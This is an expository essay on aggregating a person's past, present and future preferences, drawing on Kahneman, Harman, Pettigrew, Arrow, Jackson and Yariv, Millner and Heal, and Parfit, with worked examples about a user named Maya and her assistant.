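*When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) showed that how people judge an experience later can disagree with how it felt at the time. Participants held one hand in painfully cold water, at 14 °C, for 60 seconds. They held the other hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 while the water warmed to 15 °C, which was still painful but less so for most people. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, a significant majority chose the longer one.

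Suppose the discomfort is 8 in each of the six ten-second periods at 14 °C, and 7, 6 and 5 in the last three periods of the longer trial. Total discomfort is then 48 for the short trial and 66 for the long one. If memory instead averages the worst moment and the last, the short trial scores 8 and the long one 6.5, so the long one seems less bad. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) argue that adding moments of misery should always make an experience worse overall, but that people's memories don't follow this rule.

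If Maya's study session ends with its hardest exercise, she may remember it as worse than a session that lasted half an hour longer and ended with easy revision. An assistant that learned only from her ratings the next morning would recommend the longer session. That could be good advice if the better memory made her more willing to study the following week, but the assistant would be wrong to infer that she found the longer session more pleasant at the time. Memories can also matter in themselves, since people enjoy thinking about a good holiday for years. An assistant could ask for ratings both during and after an experience, and keep the two separate.

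Memory can also make a change of taste look like a bad choice. The students in Molouki and colleagues' study remembered less change in themselves than had occurred. If Maya makes the same mistake, she may say in December that she never really liked crime series. The ratings she gave in June are better evidence of what she liked in June.

### "I'll be glad I did it"

People also become attached to the lives their choices lead to. Suppose Maya had two job offers in August and carelessly took the worse one. By December she has close friends at work and is glad she took the job. Her gladness is reasonable, but it doesn't show that she chose well, because she would probably have made friends at the other job and been glad she took that one.

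Harman argues that expecting such gladness does not always make a choice right. The reasoning seems sensible when Harman chooses to work on a paper instead of going to a film, thinking "if I work on the paper, I'll be glad I did it". But a 14-year-old girl could reason in the same way that she should have a baby now, because she would love the child and be glad that it existed. Harman thinks she should wait, even though her later gladness would be entirely reasonable.

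The reasoning appears to rest on a principle that Harman calls Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, you should prefer something now if you reasonably expect that you will reasonably prefer it later, and that you won't be less informed or a worse judge by then. A similar principle is plausible for beliefs, because a better-informed future self is like an expert. Harman argues that preferences are different. The aim of belief is always truth, but what it is reasonable to prefer depends partly on whom a person loves at the time, and the girl doesn't yet love a child who doesn't exist.

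On this view, later gladness is a good sign that a choice was better only when the person is glad because it was better. If working on the paper is better, that fact explains both why Harman should do it and why Harman will be glad. Gladness is a poor sign when it comes from misleading evidence, from love for a particular person, or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. Maya is probably relieved on Wednesday that she studied because studying was the better choice. Her gladness about her job may come mostly from her new friends.

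Measuring how glad people are wouldn't solve this. In another of Harman's examples, a mother of four is just managing, and a fifth child would make the whole family considerably worse off. She will be intensely glad if she has the child, but only mildly glad of her prudence if she doesn't. Relying on other people's judgments has a similar problem. In *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, Harman (2015) discusses the objection that parents are unreliable witnesses about parenthood because they are glad that their own children exist. An assistant that recommended career changes because most people who made them were glad would face the same objection.

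In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) goes further and argues that "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning is always mistaken, even about whether to go for a run or watch a film. One reason is that it ignores what the person wants now. Suppose someone is choosing between a thriller and a romance and will be equally glad to have read either. If they would much rather read the romance today, they should choose it.

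Pettigrew's other objection is that the reasoning relies on the wrong comparison, which is how a future self will rank the life they have against the life they gave up. Pettigrew thinks we should compare how good each life would seem to the person living it. In one example, a cafeteria offers two menus, each with a pill that changes the diner's tastes.

| Menu | Value of lemon sorbet after the pill | Value of chocolate ice cream after the pill | Dessert served |
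|---|---|---|---|
| Pill A, then sorbet | 8 | 9 | Sorbet, worth 8 |
| Pill B, then ice cream | −9 | −8 | Ice cream, worth −8 |

After pill A, the diner loves the sorbet but wishes it were ice cream, whereas after pill B, the diner hates the ice cream but is glad it isn't sorbet. A system that tried to minimize regret would choose pill B and serve a dessert the diner hates. (This assumes that an 8 for one self can be compared with a −8 for another, as discussed in the next section.) In other cases, regret gives no guidance. Pettigrew describes a novelist whose standards will rise if she writes her book, so that she will wish she hadn't bothered, but will stay the same if she doesn't write it, so that she will wish she had.

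Pettigrew's objections are strongest against a system that treats the absence of regret as its goal. Harman uses gladness only as evidence that an option is better, which seems reasonable when the choice won't change the person much. Harman also considers a stricter test, in which a person should do something if they would reasonably be glad they did it and reasonably regret not doing it. Maya's choice of job fails this test because she would have been glad of either one. Harman leaves open whether the test is always reliable, and the cafeteria example suggests it isn't, since the test favors pill B. But one evening of study or video will hardly change what Maya likes. If she is usually glad when she has studied and sorry when she hasn't, even in weeks when nothing depended on it, an assistant has good reason to believe her.

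## Can social choice theory combine a person's selves into one?

Suppose Maya's assistant knows what she wants at different times of the week. On weekday evenings she ranks video first, studying second and housework last. On Sundays she ranks studying first, housework second and video last. On Saturday mornings she ranks housework first, video second and studying last. The assistant has to suggest one of the three for a free evening, so it lets these three selves vote on each pair of activities. Video beats studying, studying beats housework and housework beats video, each by two votes to one. Whatever the assistant suggests, two of the three selves would prefer something else.

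Social choice theory is the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one ranking. Its theorists have known about cycles like this since the Marquis de Condorcet described them in 1785.

### Arrow's theorem for one person

In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), Kenneth Arrow showed that the problem goes well beyond majority voting. Consider any rule that takes the voters' rankings of three or more options, whatever those rankings are, and returns one overall ranking. The overall ranking must be transitive, which means that if a is above b and b is above c, then a is above c. Arrow proved that no such rule can meet all three of these conditions:

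| Condition | What it requires in Maya's case |
|---|---|
| Weak Pareto | If every self prefers studying to housework, the overall ranking puts studying above housework |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The overall order of studying and video depends only on how each self orders those two, and not on where housework comes |
| No dictator | No single self's ranking becomes the overall ranking whatever the other selves prefer |

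According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*, Condorcet's cycle is one case of a much wider problem with combining many preferences into one.

Arrow modeled a rational community on the individual consumer. Like the shopper in economic theory, it would rank all its options once and then choose the highest one available. In an essay on Goethe's Faust, who complains that two souls live in his breast, Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause (1986) compared the individual to a community instead. If a person judges options from several points of view, Arrow's impossibility theorem applies to combining those views, just as it does to combining voters' preferences.

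Some people do seem to choose like a divided electorate. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, asked 62 students to choose between pairs of hypothetical marriage partners. One was very intelligent, plain and well off, another was intelligent, very good-looking and poor, and the third was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. Each partner was better than one rival on two of the three qualities and worse than the other rival on two. Seventeen students had circular preferences, as majority rule across the three qualities would produce. May concluded that no utility function can describe such preferences even approximately, because utility functions rule out cycles.

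It is therefore doubtful that people's preferences are transitive, but there is a strong reason for an assistant to use a transitive ranking. An assistant that followed Maya's cycle would replace studying with video, video with housework and housework with studying, and never settle on a plan.

The requirement that the rule work for any combination of rankings matters less for one person than for a country. Maya's selves share a memory and most of their tastes, so some combinations will never come up. When they vote on how many hours to study, for example, each self probably has a favorite number and likes other numbers less the further they are from it. Majority voting then produces no cycle, and the middle self's favorite wins. If Sunday Maya wants two hours, Saturday Maya one and evening Maya none, she studies for an hour. This doesn't help her selves choose between video, studying and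 housework, which have no natural order.

The case for Independence is also much weaker for a person's selves. In an election, a rule that violates it can reward tactical voting, where people misreport their rankings to help their favorite. Pettigrew argues that this worry disappears within one person, because the rule uses the selves' true rankings. At most, a present self might deliberately learn to hate books so that its favorite career wins. This argument is weaker for an assistant, which depends on what Maya tells it. On Sunday she could exaggerate how much she dislikes video because she expects her evening self to outvote her.

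Dropping independence also has a benefit, because where someone ranks the other options gives a rough idea of how strongly they prefer one option to another. The Borda count, which a pooled reward model follows without anyone intending it, uses this information. The guide is only rough because one person may love their first choice and care little about the other four, while another likes all five almost equally. *Individual and Social Welfare* (2022) blames the independence condition on logical positivism, which made economists reluctant to discuss any information about utility beyond what choices reveal.

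Many people think that a person's present self may decide everything, though few would accept one citizen as dictator over all the others. The next section discusses which self should have the most say. Pettigrew gives a reason to doubt even weak Pareto, which looks like the safest of the conditions. His reason depends on how strongly people want things.

### Adding up strengths of preference

If the selves' preferences have comparable strengths, the cycle in Maya's week disappears:

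| | Video | Studying | Housework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday evenings | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Sundays | 1 | 9 | 4 |
| Saturday mornings | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Average | 4.0 | 5.7 | 3.3 |

Each row gives the same ranking as before, but the averages put studying first, video second and housework last. A weighted average always gives a transitive ranking because it assigns each option one number. It also meets versions of Arrow's conditions that apply to numerical scores. If every self scores studying above housework, studying also has the higher average. The average for studying depends only on the selves' scores for studying, as long as the weights don't depend on the scores. No self is a dictator unless it has all the weight.

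The economist John Harsanyi gave the classic argument for such sums in 1955. He assumed that each person and the planner acting for them rank gambles by expected utility. If the planner also respects unanimous preferences, the planner's utility must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities.

Pettigrew's Aggregate Utility Solution applies a weighted average to a person's past, present and future selves. The value of an option a is

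V(a) = Σₛ P(s given a) × [w₁U₁(a, s) + w₂U₂(a, s) + … + wₙUₙ(a, s)]

where s is a way things might turn out, Uᵢ is the utility function of self i, and the weights add up to 1. The selves that exist, and their weights, can differ from one s to another. P is the person's current beliefs. Pettigrew doesn't average beliefs because all the selves are trying to get the facts right, and a rational person's current beliefs already take account of what they know about the others'. Utilities have no such shared target, at least if values are subjective, so a self whose values the person ignored would have grounds for complaint.

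Pettigrew's main example is Aneri, who can become a police officer or a conservation officer. She now rates the police job 3 and the conservation job 5. If she joins the police, she will come to value conformity more and rate her job 10. If she takes the conservation job, her values won't change. If we ignore her past selves and give her present self a weight of w and her future self a weight of 1 − w, the police job is worth 3w + 10(1 − w) and the conservation job is worth 5. She should join the police if w is less than 5/7.

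The answer therefore depends on w, and the rule requires only that the weights add up to 1. *Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves* (Burri, 2022) objects that the rule gives people little practical guidance, because it can usually justify either choice. Pettigrew discusses what makes some weights more reasonable than others, but doesn't claim to settle the matter. For a developer, the formula still improves on a pooled fit because it makes the weights explicit.

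Because the rule combines utilities before it ranks any options, it can override a preference that everyone shares. In one of Pettigrew's examples, Maura and Noni are deciding whether to see a film called *Washington*, which could be a biopic of the president or a modern political drama. Maura would rate the biopic 3 and the drama −5, and is 75% sure it's the biopic. Noni has the opposite ratings and is 75% sure it's the drama. Each values going at 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 5 = 1 and staying at home at 0, so both want to go. But whichever film it is, one of them would dislike it more than the other would enjoy it. Their average rating is −1 either way, so the rule favors staying at home. Two of Maya's selves could likewise agree about a course while expecting different content. Pettigrew concludes that we should combine people's reasons first, and that a group needn't follow a preference its members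 share for opposite reasons.

This creates a new problem, which Pettigrew credits to Matthias Hild. If Maura and Noni describe the outcome only as "seeing *Washington*", each rates it 1, and averaging makes going the better choice. Staying at home becomes the better choice if they describe the two possible films separately. Pettigrew's answer is to describe outcomes in enough detail to cover everything that any past, present or possible future self cares about. That is hard in practice. An app that scores "a documentary" may leave out something that matters only to Maya's later self, such as whether the film is about her new profession.

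### Why an average?

Other formulas could combine the numbers. Pettigrew defends averages with a principle of minimal mutilation, which holds that the combined scores should be no further than necessary from the scores they combine. Suppose that Maya rates an evening of documentaries 4 and an evening of crime series 7 in March, then rates them 7 and 5 in December. A developer might give each option the highest score it ever received, which is 7 for both. If we plot each pair of scores as a point on a graph, this compromise is 3 units from her March scores and 2 from her December scores. The simple average, 5.5 and 6, is closer to both, at about 1.8 units from each.

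In general, a compromise is a weighted average exactly when no other compromise is closer to every self.

The argument depends on measuring distance in a straight line. If we instead add up the differences on each option, the high-score compromise is still 3 from March and 2 from December, but the average is 2.5 from each. December Maya is then worse off with the average, and no compromise is closer to both selves than the high scores are. Pettigrew rules out this measure by adding a condition. If two sets of scores rank a pair of options the same way, swapping one set's scores for that pair must move the sets further apart, by an amount that depends only on the gaps between the scores. The condition is plausible, but someone who doubts that averaging is right could reasonably doubt the condition too.

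### Putting different years on one scale

Maya's 7 in March and her 7 in December mean the same thing only if both are on the same scale. Economists usually measure utility through gambles. If an evening of crime series is as good to Maya as a 70% chance of her best possible evening and a 30% chance of her worst, its utility is 70% of the way from the worst to the best. This gives each self a scale, but the scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. Arrow worked with rankings because he thought such scales could not be compared between people. The philosopher R. A. Briggs raised the same problem for comparisons between one person's selves.

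For a fixed set of selves, a common unit would be enough, because moving one self's zero changes every option's total by the same amount. But Aneri's police self exists only if she joins the police, so the selves' zeros have to match too. With equal weights, the police job is worth (3 + 10)/2 = 6.5, which is more than the conservation job's 5. If we moved the police self's zero so that her 10 became a 5, the police job would be worth 4, and Aneri should turn it down.

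Pettigrew rejects several standard solutions:

- **Empathy.** Harsanyi suggested that one person could imagine being each of the others and compare how good their situations are. But L. A. Paul argues that people can't do this for a self on the far side of an experience like becoming a parent.
- **The zero-one rule.** This sets everyone's worst outcome at 0 and their best at 1. Suppose a man rates an ice cream at 0.5 and then imagines a new worst outcome, as far below the old one as the old one was below his best. The ice cream rises to 0.75, although he likes it no more than before.
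- **Fixed points.** If Aneri liked chocolate and vanilla ice cream exactly as much before and after joining the police, those two outcomes could anchor the scales. But a full description of eating ice cream includes the job she has at the time, and she values that differently now.

In Pettigrew's own proposal, called matching intervals, people compare differences. Suppose that in March Maya rates housework 2, documentaries 4 and crime series 7. In December she judges that her liking for documentaries has risen by as much as the March gap between documentaries and crime series, which was 3, so her December score for documentaries is 7. She also judges that her liking for crime series has fallen by as much as the March gap between housework and documentaries, which was 2, so its score is now 5. These two scores fix both the zero and the unit of her December scale. If her December scores had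 been measured with gambles and were 100 for documentaries and 60 for crime series, the assistant could convert them, and any other December score, to the March scale by dividing by 20 and adding 2.

This is easier for people than judging how intense their desires are in absolute terms, and Burri doesn't dispute it in the review. But it relies on people remembering how much they have changed, and the students in Molouki and colleagues' study remembered less change than had occurred. Suppose Maya thinks documentaries have gained only 2.5 points and crime series have lost only 1.5. Her December scores become 6.5 and 5.5, and the gap falls from 2 to 1. Every preference her December self has would then count for half as much, whatever weight the developer gave that self. An assistant could often catch this error by asking about a third outcome and checking whether the answers are consistent.

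### When selves differ in patience

Even with a common scale, averaging causes problems if some selves are more patient than others. Economists have often modeled a person as several personalities or motives, and Jackson and Yariv (2011) list ten such models in *Collective Dynamic Choice*. Their theorem covers any group whose members share the same stream of outcomes, including "different motives within one individual".

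Suppose a patient self has a discount factor of 0.9 per period and an impatient self one of 0.5. Both discount exponentially, so neither would ever reverse a plan. A planner gives them equal weight:

| Periods ahead | Patient self | Impatient self | Average weight | Patient self's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 64% |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 76% |
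| 3 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 85% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.001 | 0.17 | 99.7% |

The planner chooses 10 now over 13 next period, because 13 × 0.70 is only 9.1. But it chooses 13 in period 11 over 10 in period 10, because the 13 is worth 2.04 and the 10 is worth 1.75. Neither self switches in this way, since the patient self prefers the 13 in both cases and the impatient self prefers the 10. The planner switches because the impatient self gives almost no weight to rewards ten periods away, which leaves the decision almost entirely to the patient self.

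Jackson and Yariv proved that any weighted sum of selves with the same tastes but different discount factors is present-biased in this way. If the discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight on a reward t periods ahead is 1/(1 + t), the hyperbolic function with k = 1.

The beta-delta model is an extreme case of the same averaging. If 30% of the weight goes to a motive that counts only today and 70% to one that counts all days equally, today has a total weight of 1 and every later day has 0.7. These weights match Maya's beta of 0.7 and delta of 1. Her study session has a value of −6 tonight and 8 tomorrow, so it is worth −6 to the impulsive motive and 2 to the patient one. The weighted average is −0.4, as before. On Sunday, when both days are still ahead, the session is worth 0 to the impulsive motive and 2 to the patient one, so the average is 1.4. We can therefore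 describe Maya's present bias as a compromise between two motives that are each consistent over time.

A planner could avoid reversals by using a single discount factor of 0.7, halfway between the patient self's 0.9 and the impatient self's 0.5. But this planner would sometimes reject a change that both selves want. Suppose a change of plan adds 47 units now, takes away 140 next period and adds 100 the period after. The patient self gains 47 − 126 + 81 = 2, and the impatient self gains 47 − 70 + 25 = 2, but the planner calculates a loss, 47 − 98 + 49 = −2.

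Jackson and Yariv's main theorem generalizes this to groups whose members all have different discount factors. A smooth collective utility function that respects the group's unanimous preferences is time consistent, as Jackson and Yariv define it, only if it copies one member's preferences and ignores everyone else's. A developer who "corrects" Maya's present bias by imposing one exponential rate may therefore be ignoring one of her motives or overriding them all.

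Voting doesn't solve the problem either. Take three selves with discount factors of 0, 0.5 and 1, and three plans. Plan A leaves things as they are. Compared with A, plan B changes rewards in the next three periods by +1, −6 and +6, and plan C changes them by +2, −6 and +3. The impatient self ranks the plans C, B, A, the middle self A, C, B, and the patient self B, A, C. B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C, each by two votes to one, so no plan wins. Plans that shift rewards in several periods don't lie along a line, as hours of study do, so the middle self's first choice can lose.

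Jackson and Yariv also ran a laboratory experiment with 60 people at the University of California, Los Angeles. Participants acted as planners, choosing between sets of payments for a group of three members. After each choice, the researchers paired participants at random and gave each one a role as one of the three members. Each participant then received what their partner's choice gave to that role. To represent patience, the researchers assigned discount factors to the group members and reduced their payments for later rewards accordingly. In one pair of choices, the two members whose payments varied had factors of 0.2 and 0.9:

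| | 105 units, sooner | 160 units, one period later |
|---|---|---|
| Sooner option available at once | Members get 105 and 105 | Members get 32 and 144 |
| Both options delayed by a period | Members get 21 and 95 | Members get 6 and 130 |

More than a third of the planners chose the sooner option in the top row and the later option in the bottom row. Across all such pairs, 75% of the planners were present-biased, and only one was time consistent. Just under a third chose as if they only added up the payments, and the rest also disliked inequality to some degree.

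Adding up the payments is enough to produce the reversal here, since the sooner option has the larger total in the top row (210 against 176) and the smaller total in the bottom row (116 against 136). The experiment suggests that people combine others' interests roughly as the theory assumes, although a larger total also meant a better average payment for the one partner whose pay was at stake. It provides much less evidence about how people combine their own motives, because the participants chose payments for someone else and mostly saw only the final payments, without dates.

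### Resetting the weights

Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, argue that Jackson and Yariv proved a narrower result than their title suggests. They use Halevy's distinction between stationarity, time invariance and time consistency. Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency combines stationarity with time invariance, so it requires the planner to rank future plans the same way at every date. A planner who drops time invariance can take several selves into account and still never reverse a plan.

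To do this, the planner has to let the weights change over time. If self i has a discount factor of βᵢ (a different beta from the one for present bias) and a starting weight of wᵢ, its weight at date τ must be

wᵢ(τ) = wᵢβᵢ^τ / Σⱼ wⱼβⱼ^τ

In the example with factors of 0.9 and 0.5, each self starts with 50% of the weight. By period 10 the patient self has 99.7%, so the planner keeps to its plan of choosing 13 in the next period over 10 now. It would reverse that choice only if it went back to equal weights in period 10. Ma (2023), in a correction with the same title, showed that Millner and Heal's formula is sufficient for time consistency but not always necessary. It is necessary if all the discount factors differ, as they do here.

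Millner and Heal give an example in which resetting the weights seems worse than letting one self's weight fall almost to zero, though that may seem unfair too. Ada and Bertha are twins who inherit a fortune at 60, and a planner gives them equal shares. Ada spends hers quickly while Bertha saves. Ten years later, a planner who resets the weights would ignore past spending and give some of Bertha's savings to Ada. Most people would object that Ada has already spent her share. Millner and Heal show that the changing weights are equivalent to fixed weights on each twin's well-being over the whole period since the inheritance.

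Resetting the weights makes more sense as a description when the group's members change. In another of Millner and Heal's examples, a country discovers oil, and each generation decides how much to extract. The people alive at the time bargain with one another, and earlier generations have no say. Millner and Heal don't claim that a country ought to decide this way.

They also reinterpret the evidence. In a study of household spending, Adams and colleagues found considerable support for a model with changing weights and took this as a sign of inconsistency. The laboratory planners made each choice once and didn't revisit it when the date arrived, so the experiment shows that their choices weren't stationary but can't show that they would have broken a plan.

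### Motives and successors

Comparing selves to voters works best for motives that a person has at the same time. At eight on Tuesday, Maya wants both to rest and to pass her exam. Her choice affects both motives, and she can compare their strengths without having to remember how she felt in another year. Jackson and Yariv assume that everyone in the group consumes the same thing, which is artificial for a household but literally true of one person's motives.

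Selves that follow one another are less like an electorate. They can't bargain, and the earlier ones act before the later ones exist. Earlier selves can also determine who the later ones are, as Aneri does when she chooses a job, whereas an election doesn't usually determine who its voters are. It isn't clear how many selves to count, either. Suppose an assistant gives each self equal weight. If it divides Maya's year in two at her change of job in August, her old tastes get half the weight. If it divides the year into months, she has seven selves from before the change and five from after it, so her old tastes get 58%.

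Whether Millner and Heal's solution suits Maya depends on which of these pictures is right. Suppose she averages an impulsive motive and a patient one on Sunday, then changes the weights over time as their formula requires. Sunday's impulsive motive gives value only to what happens on Sunday, so its weight is zero by Tuesday and she has to study. If the same motive has been there all along, it is in Ada's position, because it already counted in Sunday's average. But if Tuesday's tired Maya is a new self, she was not included in that average and is more like a new generation in the oil example.

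The formula also needs a starting date. For the twins, that is the date of the inheritance, but Maya's record starts on the day she installed an app, which has no moral significance. If her assistant restarted the count whenever she bought a new phone, the impulsive motive would regain its 30% each time.

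## Which self should have the most say?

A weighted average of Maya's selves produces a ranking only after somebody has chosen the weights. Philosophers and economists have proposed several ways to choose them, and some have argued that nobody should. These proposals can lead to different answers about the same decision, even when everyone agrees on what each self wants.

Suppose Maya's employer offers her a transfer to a town by the sea. She longed to live there for ten years and saved up for it, but now she has friends in the city and would rather stay. She expects to want somewhere quieter as she gets older, whether or not she moves. On a common scale where staying is worth 0, moving is worth 6 to her past self, −4 to her present self and 3 to her future self.

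| Who decides | Verdict on the move | What a reward learner would have to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The present self | Stay (−4) | What she wants now, or would want now if she knew the facts and thought clearly |
| Past, present and future selves equally | Go (average +1.67) | What every self wants, on one scale |
| Present and future selves equally | Stay (average −0.5) | The same, without the past |
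| Selves weighted by closeness to her present self | Depends on the weights | The same, and how closely each self is connected to her now |
| The long-run self | Depends on why she dislikes the move | Her present bias, and when the costs and benefits arrive |
| Only unanimous selves | None | Which option each self would choose |
| No self, because no true preferences lie underneath | None | Which options she might want to have |

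### The present self

The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, described a family of views called the present-aim theory. On the simplest version, people have most reason to do whatever would best fulfil the desires they have now. The deliberative version replaces these with the desires they would have now if they knew the relevant facts, were thinking clearly and were free from distorting influences. The critical version, which Parfit preferred, adds that some desires are irrational and give no reason to act, and that rationality may require people to have certain desires.

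Under the simplest version, Maya should stay. But if she dislikes the move only because she wrongly believes it would cut her pay, the deliberative version could favor going.

Parfit mainly argued against the self-interest theory, on which people should do whatever is best for themselves over their whole lives. Under this theory, Maya may favor herself over other people but may not favor the present over other times. Parfit objected that this treats "I" and "now" differently without good reason. Someone making a decision asks "What should I do now?", so if a reason can hold for one person and not for another, it can also hold at one time and not at another.

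Parfit makes this more persuasive with an example from Thomas Nagel. A young man values spontaneity, frequent risks and strong emotions, but expects that in twenty years he will value security, status and wealth. Under the self-interest theory, he must give both sets of values equal weight, and perhaps avoid signing petitions that would embarrass his conservative middle-aged self. Parfit thinks this is clearly irrational, because the man would give values he considers worthless as much weight as values he considers justified.

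The example works better for ideals than for tastes. Maya doesn't want a quiet town yet, but she doesn't think wanting one is worthless, so she has little reason to dismiss her future self's 3.

The present-aim theory also has trouble with people who knowingly harm themselves later. *Rationality and Time* (Parfit, 1984) describes a hypothetical man, Proximus, who knows the facts, thinks clearly and cares more about the near future simply because it is near. He postpones pains even when he knows that this will make them much worse. The first two versions of the theory give no grounds for criticizing him. A defender of the critical version can call his preference irrational, but then somebody has to decide which preferences are irrational, and a developer could not learn that from a record of choices, however long.

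### Every time equally

The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick treated it as an axiom of prudence that people should care equally about all parts of their lives. The simplest argument for this is that a pain hurts just as much if it comes later. Parfit calls this argument excellent but "a two-edged sword", because a pain also hurts just as much if it is someone else's. Anyone who relies on the argument should therefore also stop favoring themselves over other people.

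The philosopher David Brink replies that a person can be compensated for her own sacrifice. If Maya gives up an evening for a larger benefit next year, she gets that benefit herself, whereas she gets nothing back if she gives it up to help a stranger. This is a good reason to treat trade-offs between times differently from trade-offs between people, provided that next year's Maya is the same person in the sense that matters.

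Another problem is how to treat the past. In one of Parfit's examples, a patient wakes up in hospital with no memory of the previous day. Either they had ten hours of agonizing surgery yesterday, or they will have one hour of it later today. Most people would prefer the ten hours, because the pain would be over, and they don't consider this irrational. Parfit argues that our inability to change the past doesn't explain this preference, because people also dread future torture that they know they can't avoid.

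If people may care less about past pain, they might equally be allowed to care less about pain in the distant future. Preston Greene and Meghan Sullivan agree that the two attitudes should be judged alike, but they argue that anyone who rejects a bias toward the near future should also give up the bias toward the future over the past.

Maya should move if her past self counts equally and stay if it doesn't count at all, so her decision depends on this dispute. The hospital example doesn't settle it, because the patient can do nothing about yesterday's pain, whereas Maya can still fulfil her old wish.

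Equal weighting also requires a unit. Suppose each year counts once, and Maya's wish to live by the sea lasted ten years, her present attachment to the city lasts one, and her later wish for quiet lasts thirty. Going then leads by an average of 3.6 with the past included and 2.8 without it. Parfit finds it plausible that a very strong desire should count for more if it lasts fifty years instead of five minutes, but he is unsure whether the same is true of weak desires.

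Pettigrew argues that reason does not require equal weights, partly because people might feel alienated from decisions that gave as much say to a barely recognizable self fifty years away as to the self deciding now. Equal weights can also reward people for giving up their values. Suppose someone in an oppressive society could reform it, which would make life worth 4 to their past, present and future selves. Alternatively, they could learn to approve of the oppression, which would make life worth 2, 2 and 9. The second option has the higher average, 4.33. A rule could exclude selves with monstrous values, but it would still favor people who trade harmless commitments for ones that are easier to satisfy. (A system that shapes its users' preferences could exploit the same feature.)

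A reward learner's hardest task is estimating the future self's preferences, which people themselves predict badly. *Moral Choices for Our Future Selves* (Viganò, 2023) offers a way to respect that self without predicting what it will want. On this account, present and future selves have an equal claim to live by their own principles. Since nobody knows what the future self's principles will be, the present self should protect what almost any life requires, such as health, education, income and basic rights. For example, a young athlete may train for a professional career but should also get an education that would allow a different one.

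Maya could accept or refuse the transfer under this rule, as long as she could still change course later. An assistant would need to estimate which choices are hard to undo, and that is easier than predicting her tastes thirty years from now. But if both options satisfy the rule, the assistant would still need another way to choose between them.

### Closeness to the present self

People usually share more memories, beliefs and projects with the person they will be next month than with the person they will be in thirty years. Parfit thought this weaker connection, rather than the distance in time itself, could make it reasonable to care less about the distant self. Pettigrew applies the idea to the weights in an average of selves, and adds that selves with similar values are also more closely connected. Only values that bear on the decision matter. If Maya's future self agrees with her about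 the two towns, it shouldn't get less weight for disagreeing about something that neither choice could bring about.

Pettigrew offers these considerations for people to reflect on and does not derive exact weights. In a shorter piece for a general audience, Pettigrew describes something like a moral duty to give future selves some weight, because today's decisions affect them, while allowing the present self a bit more. This does not settle Maya's case, because the result depends on the exact weights. The move scores −1.6 with weights of 10% for the past, 70% for the present and 20% for the future, but +0.1 with weights of 20%, 50% and 30%.

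Weighting selves by how close their values are to the present self's can also leave a self with almost no say because it disagrees. Suppose a developer gives each self a weight of 1/(1 + distance), where distance is the gap between its score for the move and the present self's score. The future self's distance is 7, so its weight is 1/8. If its score rose from 3 to 300, its weight would fall to 1/305. Its weight times its score would stay below 1 however much it wanted to move, so it could never outweigh the present self's −4, which has a weight of 1. This formula is deliberately crude. A gentler one would avoid the extreme result but would still give selves less say the more they disagreed with the present one.

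Arif Ahmed objects, in an argument Pettigrew discusses, that weights like these lead to preference reversals. Connections weaken quickly at first and then slowly. For example, someone forgets scratching their nose within minutes but may remember a friend's news about a baby for years. If concern follows connection, it also falls steeply and then levels off, much like hyperbolic discounting. Other people can then exploit the reversals. In Pettigrew's example, someone pays in the morning for a ticket to *Hamilton* rather than take a free one to *In the Heights*, then pays again in the afternoon to switch to *In the Heights*.

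Pettigrew accepts that such people are exploitable but denies that this makes them irrational. They may never meet the offers that would exploit them, and no fixed preference would serve them better by both their morning and afternoon standards. This is a reasonable defense of the person, but an app company with years of Maya's data could predict when her preferences will flip and time its offers to profit.

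### The long-run self

Economists who study self-control often judge a person's choices with beta set to 1, which removes the extra weight on the present. Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin called this the long-run perspective. They imagined the person at an earlier date, with no decision to make and all the relevant days still ahead. From that date, the costs and benefits of Maya's study session both count in full, so she should study. The argument for this criterion is that she gives Tuesday extra weight only when Tuesday arrives.

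Even some economists criticize the criterion. Mitrouchev and Buonomo (2023), in *Identity, ethics and behavioural welfare economics*, cite Douglas Bernheim's complaint that "present bias" and "self-control problems" are value-laden terms. Economists who use them have already assumed that well-being is what an exponential discounter would maximize. Mitrouchev and Buonomo also quote Cass Sunstein, who points out that an impulsive act may be one of the best experiences of a person's life, even if they would have chosen otherwise in advance and later regret it.

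Pettigrew's account of temptation gives a partial reply. Bill has been an atheist all his life and has valued facing death without religion. On his deathbed he is terrified and feels drawn to call a priest. Pettigrew thinks Bill feels torn because he still has his old values but fear is interfering with his ability to act on them. Economists often describe such cases instead as a temporary change in preferences. Brenda's values, by contrast, have changed. She finds God while standing before Michelangelo's *Pietà*, and soon afterwards she is fatally injured in a car accident and calls a priest.

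If Maya is like Bill on Tuesday evenings, her present self also values studying, so the long-run criterion doesn't override it. The criterion does override her present self if she is content to watch a video and feels no conflict. An assistant would therefore need evidence of how she saw the choice at the time, as well as an estimate of beta.

The long-run criterion matters for the move only if present bias contributes to Maya's −4. Suppose that, by her present tastes, moving would bring upheaval of 18 now and benefits of 20 later. With a beta of 0.7, moving is worth 0.7 × 20 − 18 = −4 to her today but 2 in the long run, so she should go. If the upheaval were 11 and the benefits 10, moving would still be worth −4 today but −1 in the long run, so she should stay. A system could not tell these two cases apart from her refusal today alone. And if she has simply stopped liking the sea, setting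 beta to 1 changes nothing. The long-run criterion addresses present bias but gives no guidance on how to weigh selves with different tastes.

### Unanimity, and the doubt about a true self

Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to judge welfare without choosing between selves. Roughly, they count one option as better for a person only if the person never chooses the other when both are available, no matter when or in what circumstances the choice is made. A system can follow this rule without weights or a common scale if it knows which option each self would choose.

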